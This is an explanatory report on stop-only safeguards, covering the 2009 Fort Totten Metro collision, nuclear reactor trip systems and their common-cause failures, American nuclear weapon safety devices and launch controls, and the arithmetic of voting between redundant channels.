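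On 22 June 2009, a Washington Metro train ran into the back of a stationary one near Fort Totten station. Nine people died, including the driver of the moving train, and ambulances took 52 to hospital. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), in *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010), traced the collision to a wrong-side failure in one 738-foot section of track.

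Five days earlier, technicians had finished replacing one of the circuit's components and raised the transmitter's power from 30% to 55% to make the circuit work. At that setting, the transmitter produced a stray signal that leaked through the metal equipment racks to the receiver. The stray signal resembled the real one closely enough to keep the relay energised while a train stood on the track. In later tests, the fault disappeared at both 30% and 60%. The circuit had no defence against a false signal because its design protected only against a missing one.

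For five days, the circuit failed to detect almost every train, but no collision occurred. The system sent speed commands only to trains it had detected, so a train that entered the section lost its command. The onboard equipment treated a missing command as an order to stop. Most trains were moving fast enough to coast into the next section, where the system detected them again. On the day of the accident, the driver of train 214 was going about 25 mph in a 45 mph zone because of congestion. When the fail-safe rule stopped his train, it was entirely within the faulty section, where the system could not detect it.

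Train 112, behind it, had also stopped. After 39 seconds, the system began sending it a speed command of 55 mph, and the train accelerated because it was in automatic mode. A curve and a fence hid the train ahead. The driver applied the emergency brake once she could see that train, but too late to avoid a collision. The restart had looked just like the many correct ones before it, and NTSB noted that she had probably come to trust the system because it had often stopped and restarted her trains in traffic.

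The control centre's computers did detect signs of the fault, but each week they produced about 5,000 alarms for circuits that seemed wrongly occupied and 3,000 for circuits that seemed wrongly vacant. A flickering circuit could set off both kinds with no train present, so an alarm did not necessarily mean a dangerous failure. About 100 of the roughly 3,000 circuits caused most of the alarms. The Metro classed the alarms as minor, and the software cleared them after 60 seconds if nobody responded. The NTSB concluded that so many alarms would have thoroughly desensitised the controllers, who could not have been expected to notice this one.

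The protection system calculated speed commands from each circuit's current reading and kept no memory of earlier ones, so it did not flag it as impossible when train 214 disappeared from the circuit data just after entering a section. After the collision, the NTSB urged the Metro to analyse the circuit data in real time and raise an alert whenever a train disappeared.

The Metro had also been warned in 2005, when trains nearly collided twice near Rosslyn station after a circuit failed to detect stopped trains. Stored data later showed that this circuit had been faulty since at least 1988. Engineers responded with a better test, which would have exposed the Fort Totten fault as soon as the technicians finished their work, but none of the technicians the NTSB interviewed had heard of the test. When the Metro checked 1,482 circuits in late 2009, it found the same kind of stray signal reaching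 the receivers of 82 of them. In eight of those, the signal was strong enough to need correction.

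## How does a reactor trip system work, and how often does it fail?

A reactor trip system shuts down a nuclear reactor by dropping control rods into its core, where they absorb the neutrons that keep the chain reaction going. American operating data from 1984 to 1995 suggest that the automatic system in one common design would fail about once in every 45,000 times it was needed. A reactor has several sensors for most important quantities, whereas the Washington Metro relied on a single track circuit to detect trains in each section. Nearly all the remaining risk comes from common-cause failures, in which one cause disables several supposedly independent parts at once.

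### From the sensor to the falling rods

Suppose that the pressure of a reactor's cooling water rises too high. Eide, Beck and colleagues (1998), in *Reliability Study*, a report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), describe what happens next in a typical Westinghouse reactor:

1. Four sensors measure the pressure, and each feeds its own channel of electronics.
2. Each channel ends in a bistable, a switch with two states, which changes state when the pressure passes a set limit.
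3. Each bistable signals two separate sets of logic circuits, called trains.
4. If at least two of the four channels call for a trip, a logic card in each train passes the call to a driver card.
5. Each driver card opens its own train's trip breaker, a large switch in the power supply to the rods.
6. The two breakers sit one after the other on the same line, so opening either one cuts the power. The 40 to 60 clusters of control rods then fall into the core.

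Cutting the power trips the reactor because electromagnets hold the rods above the core, and gravity pulls the rods in when the current stops. A blackout or a severed cable therefore also trips the reactor. Similarly, each breaker has an undervoltage coil that needs current to keep the breaker closed. When that current stops, a latch releases and the breaker opens.

This design protects against a loss of power but not against a latch that sticks. Each breaker therefore has a second device, the shunt coil, which opens the breaker when it receives current. A power failure that disables the shunt coil triggers the undervoltage coil, so the two are unlikely to fail for the same electrical reason.

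### Copies, differences and tests

The four channels provide redundancy, or spare copies of the same part. Because a trip requires signals from two of the four channels, one broken channel can neither prevent a trip nor cause one. Redundancy helps only if the copies fail independently, so each train has its own logic and breaker. Diversity, which means using different means to do the same job, guards against a flaw that all the copies share. In a Westinghouse reactor, at least three different kinds of measurement would signal a trip in almost any upset that needed one.

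Reactor staff test for hidden failures, as railways do with tripcock checks. They compare the channels' readings every 12 hours, test the channels' electronics every three months, and calibrate the sensors about every 18 months. They test each logic train and its breaker every two months. They also move each rod cluster slightly every month and time its full drop about every 18 months.

Before 1986, a channel under test counted as a vote for a trip, so one more vote would have stopped the reactor. Westinghouse then won approval for most plants to bypass the channel instead, and to test channels quarterly rather than monthly. Bypassing a channel weakens the protection during the test, when two of the remaining three channels have to work. Eide and colleagues found no significant harm from these changes, because channel failures account for only about 10% to 20% of the system's estimated failure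 probability.

Designers also separate the protection system from the control system, which adjusts the reactor in normal operation. If both relied on one sensor, the control system could raise the power in response to a false reading, and the protection system could miss the rise. American design criteria permit some sharing if the protection system would still meet its requirements after any single shared part failed. According to Eide's *Review and Update of I&C [instrumentation and control] Component Reliability* (2016), Westinghouse's digital protection equipment, Eagle-21, passes readings to control systems through isolated outputs. The isolation prevents an electrical fault in a control system from spreading back to the protection equipment.

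### Salem, February 1983

In February 1983 the automatic trip failed twice in four days at Salem 1, a Westinghouse reactor in New Jersey. NRC's *LER No. 272/83-011 and -012* reconstructs both events. On 22 February the reactor was at 20% power during startup when part of the plant lost its electricity supply. Water levels fell rapidly in the steam generators, which carry heat away from the reactor. The protection system sent a trip signal, but neither breaker opened. The operators, already concerned about the falling levels, tripped the reactor by hand about three seconds later.

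The operators acted so quickly that nobody noticed the automatic trip had failed. Investigators concentrated on why the operators had intervened. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fission Stories #106* reports that control-room indications and computer data showed the failure, but workers did not realise it. They restarted the plant. On 25 February, at 12% power, both breakers failed again, and this time 25 seconds passed before the operators tripped the reactor.

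In both breakers, the latch in the undervoltage mechanism had stuck. At that time, the automatic signal went only to that mechanism. The manual trips worked because the manual switch also powered the shunt coil.

NRC's *Bulletin 83-01* (1983) lists earlier failures of the same mechanism at Salem and four other plants. Each failure involved only one of the two breakers, so the plants never lost their automatic trip. After a breaker stuck at the Robinson plant in 1973, Westinghouse advised operators to clean the breakers and lightly lubricate the mechanism, at first every six months. NRC's *Issue 75* attributes the Salem failures to excessive wear from improper maintenance. The second breaker offered little protection against such wear because it had the same design and maintenance as the first.

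The NRC's later analysis put the chance of core damage at about 0.23% for each event. The analysts assumed a one-in-ten chance that the operators would fail to trip the reactor by hand, and did not adjust their model for the reactor's low power. The NRC fined Salem's owners $850,000, its largest fine until then.

After Salem, Westinghouse plants changed their breakers so that the automatic signal also operates the shunt coil. Eide and colleagues conclude that this change would have prevented the Salem failures.

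### The rule on failure to trip

Engineers also call a reactor trip a scram. An anticipated transient without scram (ATWS) is an upset that designers expect to occur during a plant's life, followed by a failure of the trip system. Regulators once thought an ATWS too rare to plan for, at less than one per million years of reactor operation, because trip systems had so many redundant parts. In 1969 an advisory committee warned that trip systems might be less reliable than regulators thought because of common-cause failures, in which a single cause disables several redundant parts.

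For years the remedy remained unsettled. NRC staff considered a second, fully separate trip system but reported that nobody had proposed a completely acceptable design. In 1980 a partial failure at Browns Ferry 3, a General Electric reactor in Alabama, left 76 of its 185 control rods not fully inserted. Less than five months after Salem, Dircks (1983), in *Amendments to 10 CFR 50 Related to Anticipated Transients Without Scram*, asked the commissioners to approve a final rule, which they issued in June 1984. NRC's *Requirements for reduction of risk from anticipated transients without scram (ATWS) events* sets different duties for different reactors:

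| Reactor type | Equipment required besides the trip system |
|---|---|
| All pressurized water reactors | Independent equipment that automatically starts a backup water supply to the steam generators and shuts off the turbine |
| Pressurized water reactors by Combustion Engineering or Babcock & Wilcox | In addition, a second trip system that cuts power to the control rods |
| Boiling water reactors | A separate way to insert the rods, a system that pumps a neutron-absorbing boron solution into the reactor, and an automatic shutdown of the pumps that circulate its water |

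The rule requires trip-related equipment to be independent and diverse, but only "from sensor output" onwards. The backup may use the same sensors as the main system, so if those sensors are wrong, both may fail. The rule requires Westinghouse reactors to have equipment that limits the consequences of a failed trip, but it doesn't require a second trip system.

### Estimating a failure that has not happened

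Eide and colleagues examined about 15,000 event records from American Westinghouse reactors for 1984 to 1995. In that period the reactors had 1,845 unplanned trips, and the trip system as a whole never failed. This is a good record, but too short to establish a failure rate as low as one in tens of thousands. Statisticians conventionally count half a failure when none has occurred, which gives an estimate of about one failure in 3,700 trips. Including tests as well as unplanned trips lowers the estimate to about one in 10,000.

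To do better, Eide and colleagues used a fault tree, which works backwards from the failure of the whole system to the combinations of smaller failures that could cause it. In their tree, the trip fails if both breakers stay closed, both trains fail, too many channels fail, or at least 10 of about 50 rod clusters do not drop. Parts fail far more often than whole systems, so they had records of 800 to 900 actual or possible component failures to work from.

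The driver cards illustrate the arithmetic. Each train has only one, and Eide and colleagues estimated that a card fails on 3.4 in 10,000 demands. If $q$ is that probability and $\beta$ is the share of failures that disable both cards together, then roughly

$$P(\text{both fail}) \approx q^2 + \beta q$$

The first term, the chance of two unrelated failures, is about 1 in 9 million. The estimated chance of a failure from a shared cause is about 1 in 100,000, which corresponds to a $\beta$ of about 3%. A shared-cause failure is therefore almost 90 times as likely as two unrelated failures. A third card of the same kind would nearly eliminate coincidental failures but might do little to prevent those with a shared cause.

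Common-cause failures account for about 95% of the estimated failure probability for the analogue Westinghouse system. The largest contributor is common-cause failure of the two driver cards (46% of the total), followed by that of the bistables (11.5%), the logic cards (9.7%), the signal-processing modules (7.8%), the breakers (7.4%) and the rods (5.5%).

The estimate for the driver cards depends heavily on judgement. In 1989 maintenance work disabled both cards at one plant, but the calculation excludes this event because staff found the damage before the reactor returned to power. That exclusion is questionable because in June 1991 another plant restarted with one card damaged by maintenance, and staff discovered the damage only after an unplanned trip. *Westinghouse Reactor Protection System Unavailability, 1984–1995* (Eide, Calley and colleagues, 1999) acknowledges that the starting assumptions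 about shared causes can significantly change the result.

### Differences between designs

The NRC commissioned similar studies of reactors from the other three American makers. A second *Reliability Study* (Eide, Beck and colleagues, 1999) covers General Electric reactors over the same period. The NRC's *Combustion Engineering Reactor Protection System Executive Summary* and its *Reliability Study* of Babcock & Wilcox reactors extend to 1998. The table gives estimated failures per million demands.

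| Design | Automatic trip alone | With operators as backup |
|---|---|---|
| Westinghouse, analogue channels | 22 | 5.5 |
| Westinghouse, Eagle-21 channels | 20 | 4.5 |
| General Electric | 5.8 | 2.6 |
| Combustion Engineering, four versions | 6.5 to 7.5 | 1.6 to 5.7 |
| Babcock & Wilcox, Davis-Besse | 1.6 | 0.84 |
| Babcock & Wilcox, Oconee type | 0.78 | 0.0087 |

The uncertainties are wide. The 90% range for the analogue Westinghouse system is 5.8 to 57 failures per million demands, which overlaps with General Electric's range of 1.8 to 14. The Oconee type's range, 0.13 to 2.4, is entirely below Westinghouse's, so the Oconee type probably does fail less often than the Westinghouse system.

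Oconee's advantage is that its two trips drop different groups of rods. The breakers drop the safety rods, and a separate electronic trip drops the regulating rods. At Davis-Besse both methods drop all the rods, so a fault that makes the rods stick can defeat both, even if the trip signals are different.

The value of operators also depends on where the failure lies. Allowing for a manual trip cuts the Westinghouse estimate by about 75%, because the manual signal bypasses the driver cards. It cuts the General Electric estimate by only 55%, because manual and automatic trips use the same valves to move the rods. Operators are a much better backup when the system detects the danger but fails to act than when it fails to detect the danger. The Westinghouse study assumes that operators fail to act 1% of the time if the trip signals reach the control room, but 50% of the time if most of the signals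 are missing.

Oconee's figure with operators included, about one failure in 115 million demands, should not be taken literally. It is the product of a very small estimate and an assumed 1% rate of human error, and no realistic amount of operating experience could confirm it.

Eide and colleagues also excluded spurious trips from the Westinghouse estimate, classing a breaker that opened by itself as fail-safe. Their figures therefore cannot show whether a design keeps missed stops rare by causing many needless ones. A nuclear-command layer would need evidence about both kinds of error.

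### Were the breakers still the weak point?

In most earlier studies, common-cause failure of the breakers was the predicted dominant cause of trip system failure. WASH-1400, a 1975 government study of reactor risk, attributed 48% of the system's failure probability to the breakers. A later study of the Seabrook plant put their share at 92%. In the data from 1984 to 1995, the breakers' common-cause share was 7.4% when manual trips were excluded and 29% when they were included.

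The two earlier estimates described breakers without an automatic shunt trip, so they do not contradict the later one. In 1983 NRC staff put the chance of both breakers failing together at 1 in 5,000 without the automatic shunt trip and 1 in 20,000 with it. Eide and colleagues estimated about 1 in 600,000, and they attribute the lower figure to better maintenance as well as the shunt trip.

This probably overstates the improvement somewhat. The most serious breaker faults are mechanical or electrical faults that defeat both coils. The records contained five of these, all found by tests while plants were shut down, but the calculation used 13,546 demands in which none occurred. Even if the joint failure rate were five times higher than estimated, though, the driver cards would contribute more to failures of the automatic trip.

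### What digital systems change

In an Eagle-21 channel, one digital processor replaces the separate analogue modules for pressure and temperature. It checks itself continuously and detects most faults almost at once, whereas an analogue fault might go undetected until the next quarterly test. But one processor failure can disable both measurements in its channel. The estimated overall failure rate fell only slightly, from 22 to 20 per million demands, because the upgrade did not change the driver cards, breakers or rods. The Combustion Engineering study likewise found no difference between plants with analogue and digital core-protection calculators.

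Shared software is harder to assess. If all four channels run the same program, an unusual combination of readings could lead them all to the same wrong answer, and the vote between them would not reveal the error. Across the four makers' designs, about 80% of the common-cause events in the NRC's studies came from normal wear or parts drifting out of specification, and most were partial degradations. Periodic tests are good at finding such problems. Software doesn't wear out, and a test exposes a programming mistake only if it reproduces the conditions that trigger it.

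The operating record is encouraging but short. Eide found no common-cause failures in the Eagle-21 equipment at 12 plants from 1998 to 2015, though either of two events might have developed into one. In one of these events, staff used the wrong instrument to calibrate the limits for high water level, which is a human error rather than a software fault. With no failures in 216 reactor-years, the true rate could still be as high as about one per 70 reactor-years, at 95% confidence.

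Since 1993, NRC policy has required applicants to analyse how a common-cause failure in a digital system would affect each accident in the plant's safety analysis, and to provide a diverse means of protection if such a failure could disable a safety function. The NRC later broadened the policy. Veil's *Revision of Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures in Digital Instrumentation and Control* describes the staff's request to let applicants make more use of risk estimates. NRC's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024) guides reviewers in judging whether a design has enough diversity and enough layers of protection against hidden design defects. In March 2026 the agency released two further draft volumes, *Protecting Against Hazards from Common Causes in Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems*.

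Wider use of risk estimates makes sense where the estimates are good, but those for software are still poor. Liu and Ma (2026), in *Operating Experience Data Analysis for Digital Instrumentation and Control System Reliability*, list common-cause failures among the challenges that digital systems bring to risk assessment. Liu, Ma and Lane (2026), in *Reliability Study of Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems in Nuclear Power Plants*, add that operating experience is limited and that plants classify failures inconsistently. A diverse backup reduces dependence on such estimates because it can work despite an unforeseen mistake in the main software, as long as it does not share that mistake.

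## Which stop-only safeguards do nuclear forces already have?

American nuclear forces have relied on stop-only devices since the 1950s. Some keep a warhead from detonating in a crash or fire, and others keep a missile crew from launching without a code from higher command. Their designers use many of the same methods as reactor engineers, including independent parts of different kinds. But a false stop can have far worse consequences in a weapon, because nobody can repair a dud warhead on its way to a target, while operators can restart a reactor after a needless trip. Other nuclear states have published much less about their devices.

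### From loose cores to strong links

Crews made the first atomic bombs safe by keeping a capsule of nuclear material apart from the explosives and inserting it late, often in the aircraft on the way to the target. Plummer and Greenwood (1998), in *The History of Nuclear Weapon Safety Devices*, call this the ultimate in detonation safety, because there was no nuclear weapon until someone assembled the parts. But assembly took time, and people feared that a surprise attack would not leave enough of it. In the late 1950s designers began sealing the nuclear material inside the warhead, so switches had to prevent an unintended detonation instead.

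One safeguard was the ready/safe switch, which a small motor turned when it received 28 volts from the aircraft. Another is the environmental sensing device, which closes a circuit only after the weapon has gone through the conditions of a real flight. For a missile warhead, these are strong acceleration, free fall and then deceleration, so a thief who took only the warhead could not easily make the device close the circuit. The device is less useful in a bomb, because a bomb that falls out of a disintegrating aircraft goes through much the same conditions as one the crew drops on purpose.

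On 24 January 1961, a B-52 carrying two nuclear bombs broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina. One bomb's parachute opened, and the bomb landed with little damage. Jason Weaver's *One in a Million, Given the Accident* recounts that the breakup and fall had damaged or activated three of that bomb's four safety mechanisms. Only the ready/safe switch, still set to safe, kept the firing signal from the explosives. On other flights, short circuits or human error had turned that switch to ready.

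Weaver is an engineer at Sandia National Laboratories, which develops many of the non-nuclear parts of American warheads. In the late 1960s, a new safety department there tested how those parts behaved in accidents. The tests showed that a melting circuit board could make new connections, although designers had assumed that a fire would break the circuit by melting soldered joints. They also showed that an impact or stray current could force a switch closed. The department showed the charred boards to visiting defence officials. Within two years it had a new approach, called Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety.

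In this design, a barrier encloses the parts that set off the warhead and keeps electrical energy away from them. Energy can pass only through a strong link, a rugged mechanical switch that lets it through after receiving a particular pattern of pulses, often 24 of them. If each stray pulse were as random as a coin toss, a series of 24 would match the pattern about once in 17 million tries. Most strong links allow only one try and lock if any pulse is wrong. Faults in a burning aircraft are not random in this way, so engineers also choose patterns that wiring faults and other natural sources are very unlikely to produce.

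A warhead typically has two strong links in series. One needs a signal that a person has deliberately sent, and the other needs a signal showing that the weapon has followed a proper flight path. Because a strong link allows only one try, one error in a genuine signal would cause a false stop by disabling the weapon. Safety analysts have therefore advised against having people type the pattern by hand.

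No barrier can survive every fire, so designers add a weak link, a part that the warhead needs for detonation and that fails early. A common choice is the capacitor that stores the firing energy, made with materials that melt at a fairly low temperature. In a jet-fuel fire, it should melt and leave the warhead permanently inoperable before the barrier or the strong link gives way. In the first generation of these devices, from the early 1970s, the capacitor was not always close to the strong link, so a local hot spot could defeat the strong link first. In one later design, the strong link holds a small explosive pellet out of line between the detonator and the main charge, and the pellet is also the weak link.

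Adoption was slow. The Army opposed sensing devices on missile warheads in the late 1950s because an extra switch was one more part that could fail in war, and similar objections delayed later improvements. Only half of the American stockpile used the new approach in 1990, more than two decades after engineers first recommended it. Production has since become routine. Sandia Lab News (2013) reported that a factory in Kansas City had built its 1,000th strong link for the W76-1 submarine warhead.

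### The Walske criteria

Until 1968, American agencies calculated the risk of an accidental detonation in incompatible ways. Some estimated the chance of a detonation once an accident had happened, while others included the chance of the accident itself. It was often unclear whether a figure applied to one weapon or all of them, or to a year or a lifetime. One early Defense Department study recommended limiting the annual risk to 1 in 100,000 for hydrogen bombs and 1 in 125 for atomic bombs, on the assumption that the public would tolerate nuclear accidents about as often as major natural disasters.

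That year Carl Walske, the defense secretary's assistant for atomic energy, set the limits of one in a billion and one in a million that still apply to American warheads, now known as the Walske criteria. The one-in-a-million limit assumes that an accident has already happened, so designers cannot meet it by arguing that accidents are rare. Walske also required warheads to be "one-point safe", meaning that if the high explosive goes off at a single point, as it might in a crash, the chance of a nuclear yield above the equivalent of four pounds of TNT must be less than one in a million.

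The accident record cannot show that a warhead meets these limits. The United States had 32 nuclear weapon accidents between 1950 and 1980, and none caused a nuclear detonation. Even if every accident had put a complete warhead at risk, which the early ones did not, this record would establish with 95% confidence only that the chance of a nuclear detonation was below about 9% per accident.

Engineers therefore estimate the reliability of separate subsystems and multiply the results. Two subsystems that each fail in one accident in 1,000 would both fail in one accident in a million if their failures are independent. As with the driver cards in Westinghouse reactors, even a small shared cause of failure would make this estimate too low. If 1% of each subsystem's failures also disabled the other, both would fail about once in 90,000 accidents, or 11 times the limit. Designers use different mechanisms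 for the two strong links to reduce this risk, but Plummer and Greenwood note that they have sometimes lacked the space to give each strong link its own weak link.

The Walske limits end when deliberate arming begins, so they leave the decision to use the weapon entirely outside their scope.

### The W47's safing wire

The W47, the warhead on the Navy's first Polaris submarine missiles, had a wire containing boron and cadmium in the centre of its nuclear core. Both elements absorb neutrons, so the wire was supposed to damp the chain reaction if the explosives went off by accident. A mechanism withdrew the wire to arm the warhead.

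After the warhead had been in storage for a while, the wire tended to break as it was pulled out, and a warhead with part of the wire still inside might not work. Much of the American missile submarine fleet carried defective warheads until designers changed the mechanism.

A railway engineer would call the broken wire a right-side failure because it left the protection in place. For a nuclear deterrent it was a false stop, which stayed hidden because the wire came out only when the warhead was armed. Aiming a second warhead at the same target was a poor remedy because the W47s shared a design and aged in similar conditions, so both could fail in the same way.

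### Permissive action links

Strong links protect against accidents, not thieves, and the government usually does not classify their pulse patterns. The permissive action link (PAL), a coded lock, is meant to prevent anyone without the code from arming the weapon.

PALs grew out of concern about American weapons on allied bases. Around 1960, a congressional inspection team visited an airfield in Germany and found an aircraft loaded with nuclear weapons, with a German pilot in the cockpit. The only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. The sentry said he would shoot the pilot if he tried to take off without permission, and Harold Agnew, a physicist with the team, told him to shoot the bomb instead.

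President Kennedy halted the spread of nuclear weapons to NATO allies, and Sandia developed permissive action links, which lock the weapons, as an urgent project. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had argued that "no single device can be expected to increase both safety and readiness". The locks were first called "prescribed action links", and officials chose "permissive" partly because it sounded less restrictive to the military.

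The chiefs' argument was overstated. PALs let commanders disperse weapons in a crisis, making them harder to destroy, while keeping control of them. This helped persuade the military to accept PALs. Even so, when two NATO members fought in 1974, the defense secretary learned that many tactical weapons still had no PAL.

Early PALs used three- or four-digit codes, while later ones use six or twelve digits and disable the weapon after too many wrong codes. If a six-digit lock allowed ten guesses, a thief guessing at random would have a 1 in 100,000 chance of opening it. Designers also placed the lock deep inside the weapon, so that trying to bypass it should leave the weapon useless until a factory rebuilds it.

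A PAL gives much less protection once the president has released the codes. According to an analysis in War on the Rocks, the danger of an unauthorized launch grows after a first limited strike, when leaders most need tight control to keep the war from spreading.

### Stopping a Minuteman launch

Earlier American intercontinental missiles stood close to their launch crews, but with the Minuteman, which entered service in 1962, five underground launch centres commanded 50 missiles in scattered silos. Adkins's *ICBM Command and Control* describes the cable network that joined them, which at first had no encryption or way to authenticate commands. The Air Force kept the cables under air pressure so that a cut would set off an alarm, although farm machinery was a more likely cause of cuts than sabotage.

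The U.S. Air Force's *Fletcher Committee Report* (1961) examined this system before it entered service. The committee found that existing safety rules, written mainly for people handling weapons, did not suit a system this automated. Equipment specifications put the chance of some failures as low as 1 in 10²⁵. The committee thought figures so small had very little meaning, because engineers were much more likely to have overlooked the worst failure.

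The committee recommended a launch enable system that would keep each missile disabled until an enabling order arrived through a channel separate from the launch command network. The same system could interrupt a "ripple", in which missiles leave one after another, if the war plan was reported to be wrong or the first missile to have been launched by mistake. The committee favoured any measure that added safety without reducing use of the force, but wrote that nobody had yet found the proper balance where the two conflicted.

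Today a Minuteman crew first enables the missile and then sends a launch vote by turning keys and switches together. The missile needs votes from two crews to launch. According to Wiese's Air Force article *The myth of the big red button*, a launch centre can try to inhibit a launch, but several others can override it if the order was proper.

The physicist Frank von Hippel wrote that there was no system to deal with a "mistaken or unauthorized launch" of these missiles. Costlow (2024), in *A Challenge to Von Hippel's Essay on ICBMs*, replied that every launch centre can send an inhibit order, as can the aircraft that can launch the missiles if the centres are lost. He added that Air Force software rules make it much easier to inhibit a launch than to enable one. Costlow is right about unauthorized launches, but his examples do little to address a mistaken launch that the president has authorized,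 since crews are supposed to carry out such an order.

One narrower safeguard, in use since the 1970s, has a second launch centre check any changes that the first sends to a missile's stored data, and a mismatch aborts the change. Another is a key-operated switch in each silo that maintenance workers use to isolate the missile from outside launch signals. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Simple Method for Taking U.S. Land-Based Nuclear Missiles Off High Alert* (2015) proposed using this switch on the whole land-based force. Crews could restore the missiles to alert within two days, which would be far too late in a surprise attack.

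Crews have also improvised ways to stop a launch. Blair (2015), a former launch officer, writes that when instruments suggested a missile was about to launch by itself, a security team would park its truck on the silo lid, hoping the truck would fall in and crush the missile when the lid blew aside.

### The row of zeros

The enable step protects against a rogue crew only if the crew lacks something it needs to take that step. Blair claims that before 1977 crews had everything they needed, because the panel that unlocked the missiles had to show eight zeros and every crew knew this. In a document for Congress, the Air Force denied that crews had ever used "a code consisting of eight zeroes" to enable or launch a Minuteman.

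Blair bases his answer on Air Force manuals. Under the manual in force in 1973, crews were to keep the panel's eight thumbwheels at 00000000 in normal conditions. They were to enable the missiles by turning a switch, and the launch checklist had no step for entering a code. The 1978 manual, issued after the Air Force had replaced the panels, added a step for inserting an unlock code. Blair also quotes the official 1977 history of Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the missile force. According to the history, SAC needed to remove the enable code from the launch centres to end their "independent launch capability". Crews would then receive the code only with a launch order.

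The Air Force's denial may still be literally true. According to the 1973 manual, turning the switch released a "secure code" to another panel, so the zeros could have been just the position of the wheels, while a different code went to the missile. Either way, the safeguard was inadequate, because the crew could enable its missiles without receiving anything from outside, much as the Chiltern driver could reset his own tripcock. Blair has the stronger argument on this point, which matters more than whether the code was all zeros.

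Readiness seems to explain why the arrangement lasted. According to Blair's account, relayed by IFLScience, SAC worried less about unauthorized launches than about being able to launch quickly when ordered. SAC changed the panels because it wanted to save money by employing fewer crews. To make the extra shifts bearable, it decided to let one of the two officers on duty sleep. This weakened the rule that two people must watch each other, so SAC needed a technical barrier to compensate.

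### Destroying a missile after launch

Once an American nuclear missile has left its launcher, nobody can recall or disarm it. Test missiles usually carry explosives that a safety officer can set off by radio if the missile veers off course, but operational missiles do not. Under a 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, a country whose nuclear weapon is launched accidentally or without authorization must make every effort to render it harmless or destroy it. Frankel (1990), in *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction*, pointed out that the United States had never deployed the means to do so remotely. He searched archives and questioned officials but found no official study of the idea.

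Frankel, a physicist, proposed a system to fill the gap. Satellites, radar or sensors near the silos would detect a launch, and officials would determine whether anyone had authorized it. If nobody had, they would send a coded destruct signal to the missile by satellite. He calculated that a transmitter in high orbit would need no more than 12 watts. Whoever had the power to order a launch would also have the power to order the missile's destruction.

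Proving that the missile was gone would be harder. The simplest method would be to disarm the warhead in flight, but the country in its path would still see it coming and might retaliate. Radar would detect a conventional explosion, but the warhead might survive it, and the explosion could be a trick. Frankel therefore considered a very small nuclear detonation near the top of the flight path, because other countries could detect its X-rays. A cruise missile could instead turn towards an ocean or the North Pole.

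The military objected that an enemy might use the system first. General Thomas Power, an early head of SAC, warned that people with inside knowledge might "dud" the weapons. Allen and Levin (2024), in *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight*, take this remark from a history by the journalist Eric Schlosser, who reports that SAC refused to put destruct devices on operational missiles because it feared the Soviet Union might find a way to detonate them all in flight.

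To guard against an enemy guessing the code, Frankel would use a random 32-bit number, which has about 4.3 billion possible values. If a missile accepted 100 tries, the enemy would have about one chance in 43 million of destroying it. An enemy who intercepted one random code would also learn nothing about the next.

Theft of the codes is harder to rule out. Frankel suggested splitting each code between several centres and giving each centre codes for only some of the missiles. The system could also work differently in war than in peace. But he accepted that nothing could eliminate the risk of espionage, and he quoted McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, as saying that a president would want to hear that there was no risk.

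Without a destruct command, a rare accident could destroy a city and perhaps start a war. But someone who stole the codes for such a command might disarm much of the force in the war it exists to deter, and building more missiles would help little if their codes were stolen too. The refusal to adopt a destruct command is therefore understandable, but weighing these risks depends on how likely each event is. Frankel thought that during the Cold War an unauthorized launch might have been about as likely as an authorized one, although governments spent far more on ensuring that an authorized launch could happen.

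Allen, a retired Marine general, and Levin, who runs a technology company, argue that modern encryption has greatly weakened the case against a destruct command. They want the Air Force to include one in Sentinel, the planned replacement for the Minuteman. An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to fly from the United States to Russia and could receive a signal for most of that time. In the last minute or so, hot gas around the warhead would block radio signals until a few seconds before detonation. Encryption helps against an enemy who intercepts or imitates the signal, but much less against an insider who steals the code.

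Allen and Levin's best example is the false alarm of 1983, when the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov dismissed a satellite warning of an American attack. The warning turned out to come from sunlight reflected off clouds. Allen and Levin write that if the Soviet Union had launched its missiles, its commanders would have realised their mistake within minutes. With a destruct command, they could then have destroyed the missiles in flight.

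### A false warning passes every check

If an American president ordered a launch because of a similar false warning, none of these devices would stop it automatically. The codes would be valid, so two crews would turn their keys, and the other crews would have no reason to send an inhibit command. The sensors would then detect a real flight, and the strong links would receive the right pulses.

These devices check conditions that engineers can define exactly in advance, such as a code, an acceleration or a pattern of pulses, so designers can test them and support probability claims such as one in a million. No one has a comparable definition of a wise launch order. An inhibit or destruct command could stop a mistaken launch, but only if a person recognised the mistake in time and sent the command.

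## How is a missed stop traded against a false one?

Engineers trade missed stops against false ones mainly by choosing how many channels must signal a trip. If one channel is enough, a dead channel rarely prevents a needed stop, but any faulty one can cause a needless stop. Requiring several channels makes needless stops less likely and missed stops more likely. A similar calculation gives a rough test of whether an automatic block on nuclear use would do more good than harm, although nobody can measure most of its inputs.

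### Voting rules

Under M-out-of-N voting, often written MooN, a system trips when at least M of its N channels signal a trip. A 2oo3 system needs signals from at least two of its three channels.

Missed stops come from dangerous faults, which leave a channel unable to signal a trip. Suppose such faults occur in a channel at a constant rate $\lambda$ and stay hidden until staff test and repair the channel at the end of each interval $T$. At time $t$ after a test, the probability that the channel has failed is about $\lambda t$, provided $\lambda t$ is small. This probability rises from zero to $\lambda T$ over the interval and averages $\lambda T/2$, which is the channel's average probability of failure on demand (PFD).

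A 1oo2 system misses a stop only if both channels are dead. The chance of that at time $t$ is $(\lambda t)^2$, which averages $(\lambda T)^2/3$. A 2oo2 system misses if either channel is dead, so its figure is twice that of one channel. A 2oo3 system misses if any two channels are dead. There are three such pairs, and each contributes $(\lambda T)^2/3$. In a 2oo4 system three channels have to be dead, and each of the four possible trios contributes $(\lambda T)^3/4$. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, give the general formula for identical, independent channels that staff test at the same time:

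$$\text{PFD} \approx \binom{N}{N-M+1}\frac{(\lambda T)^{N-M+1}}{N-M+2}$$

Adding a second device that can stop a process makes a missed stop less likely but a false stop more likely. *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae* (Ye, 2020) gives the example of a pipeline with two shutdown valves in series. Either valve can stop the flow in an emergency, but either can also close when there is no emergency.

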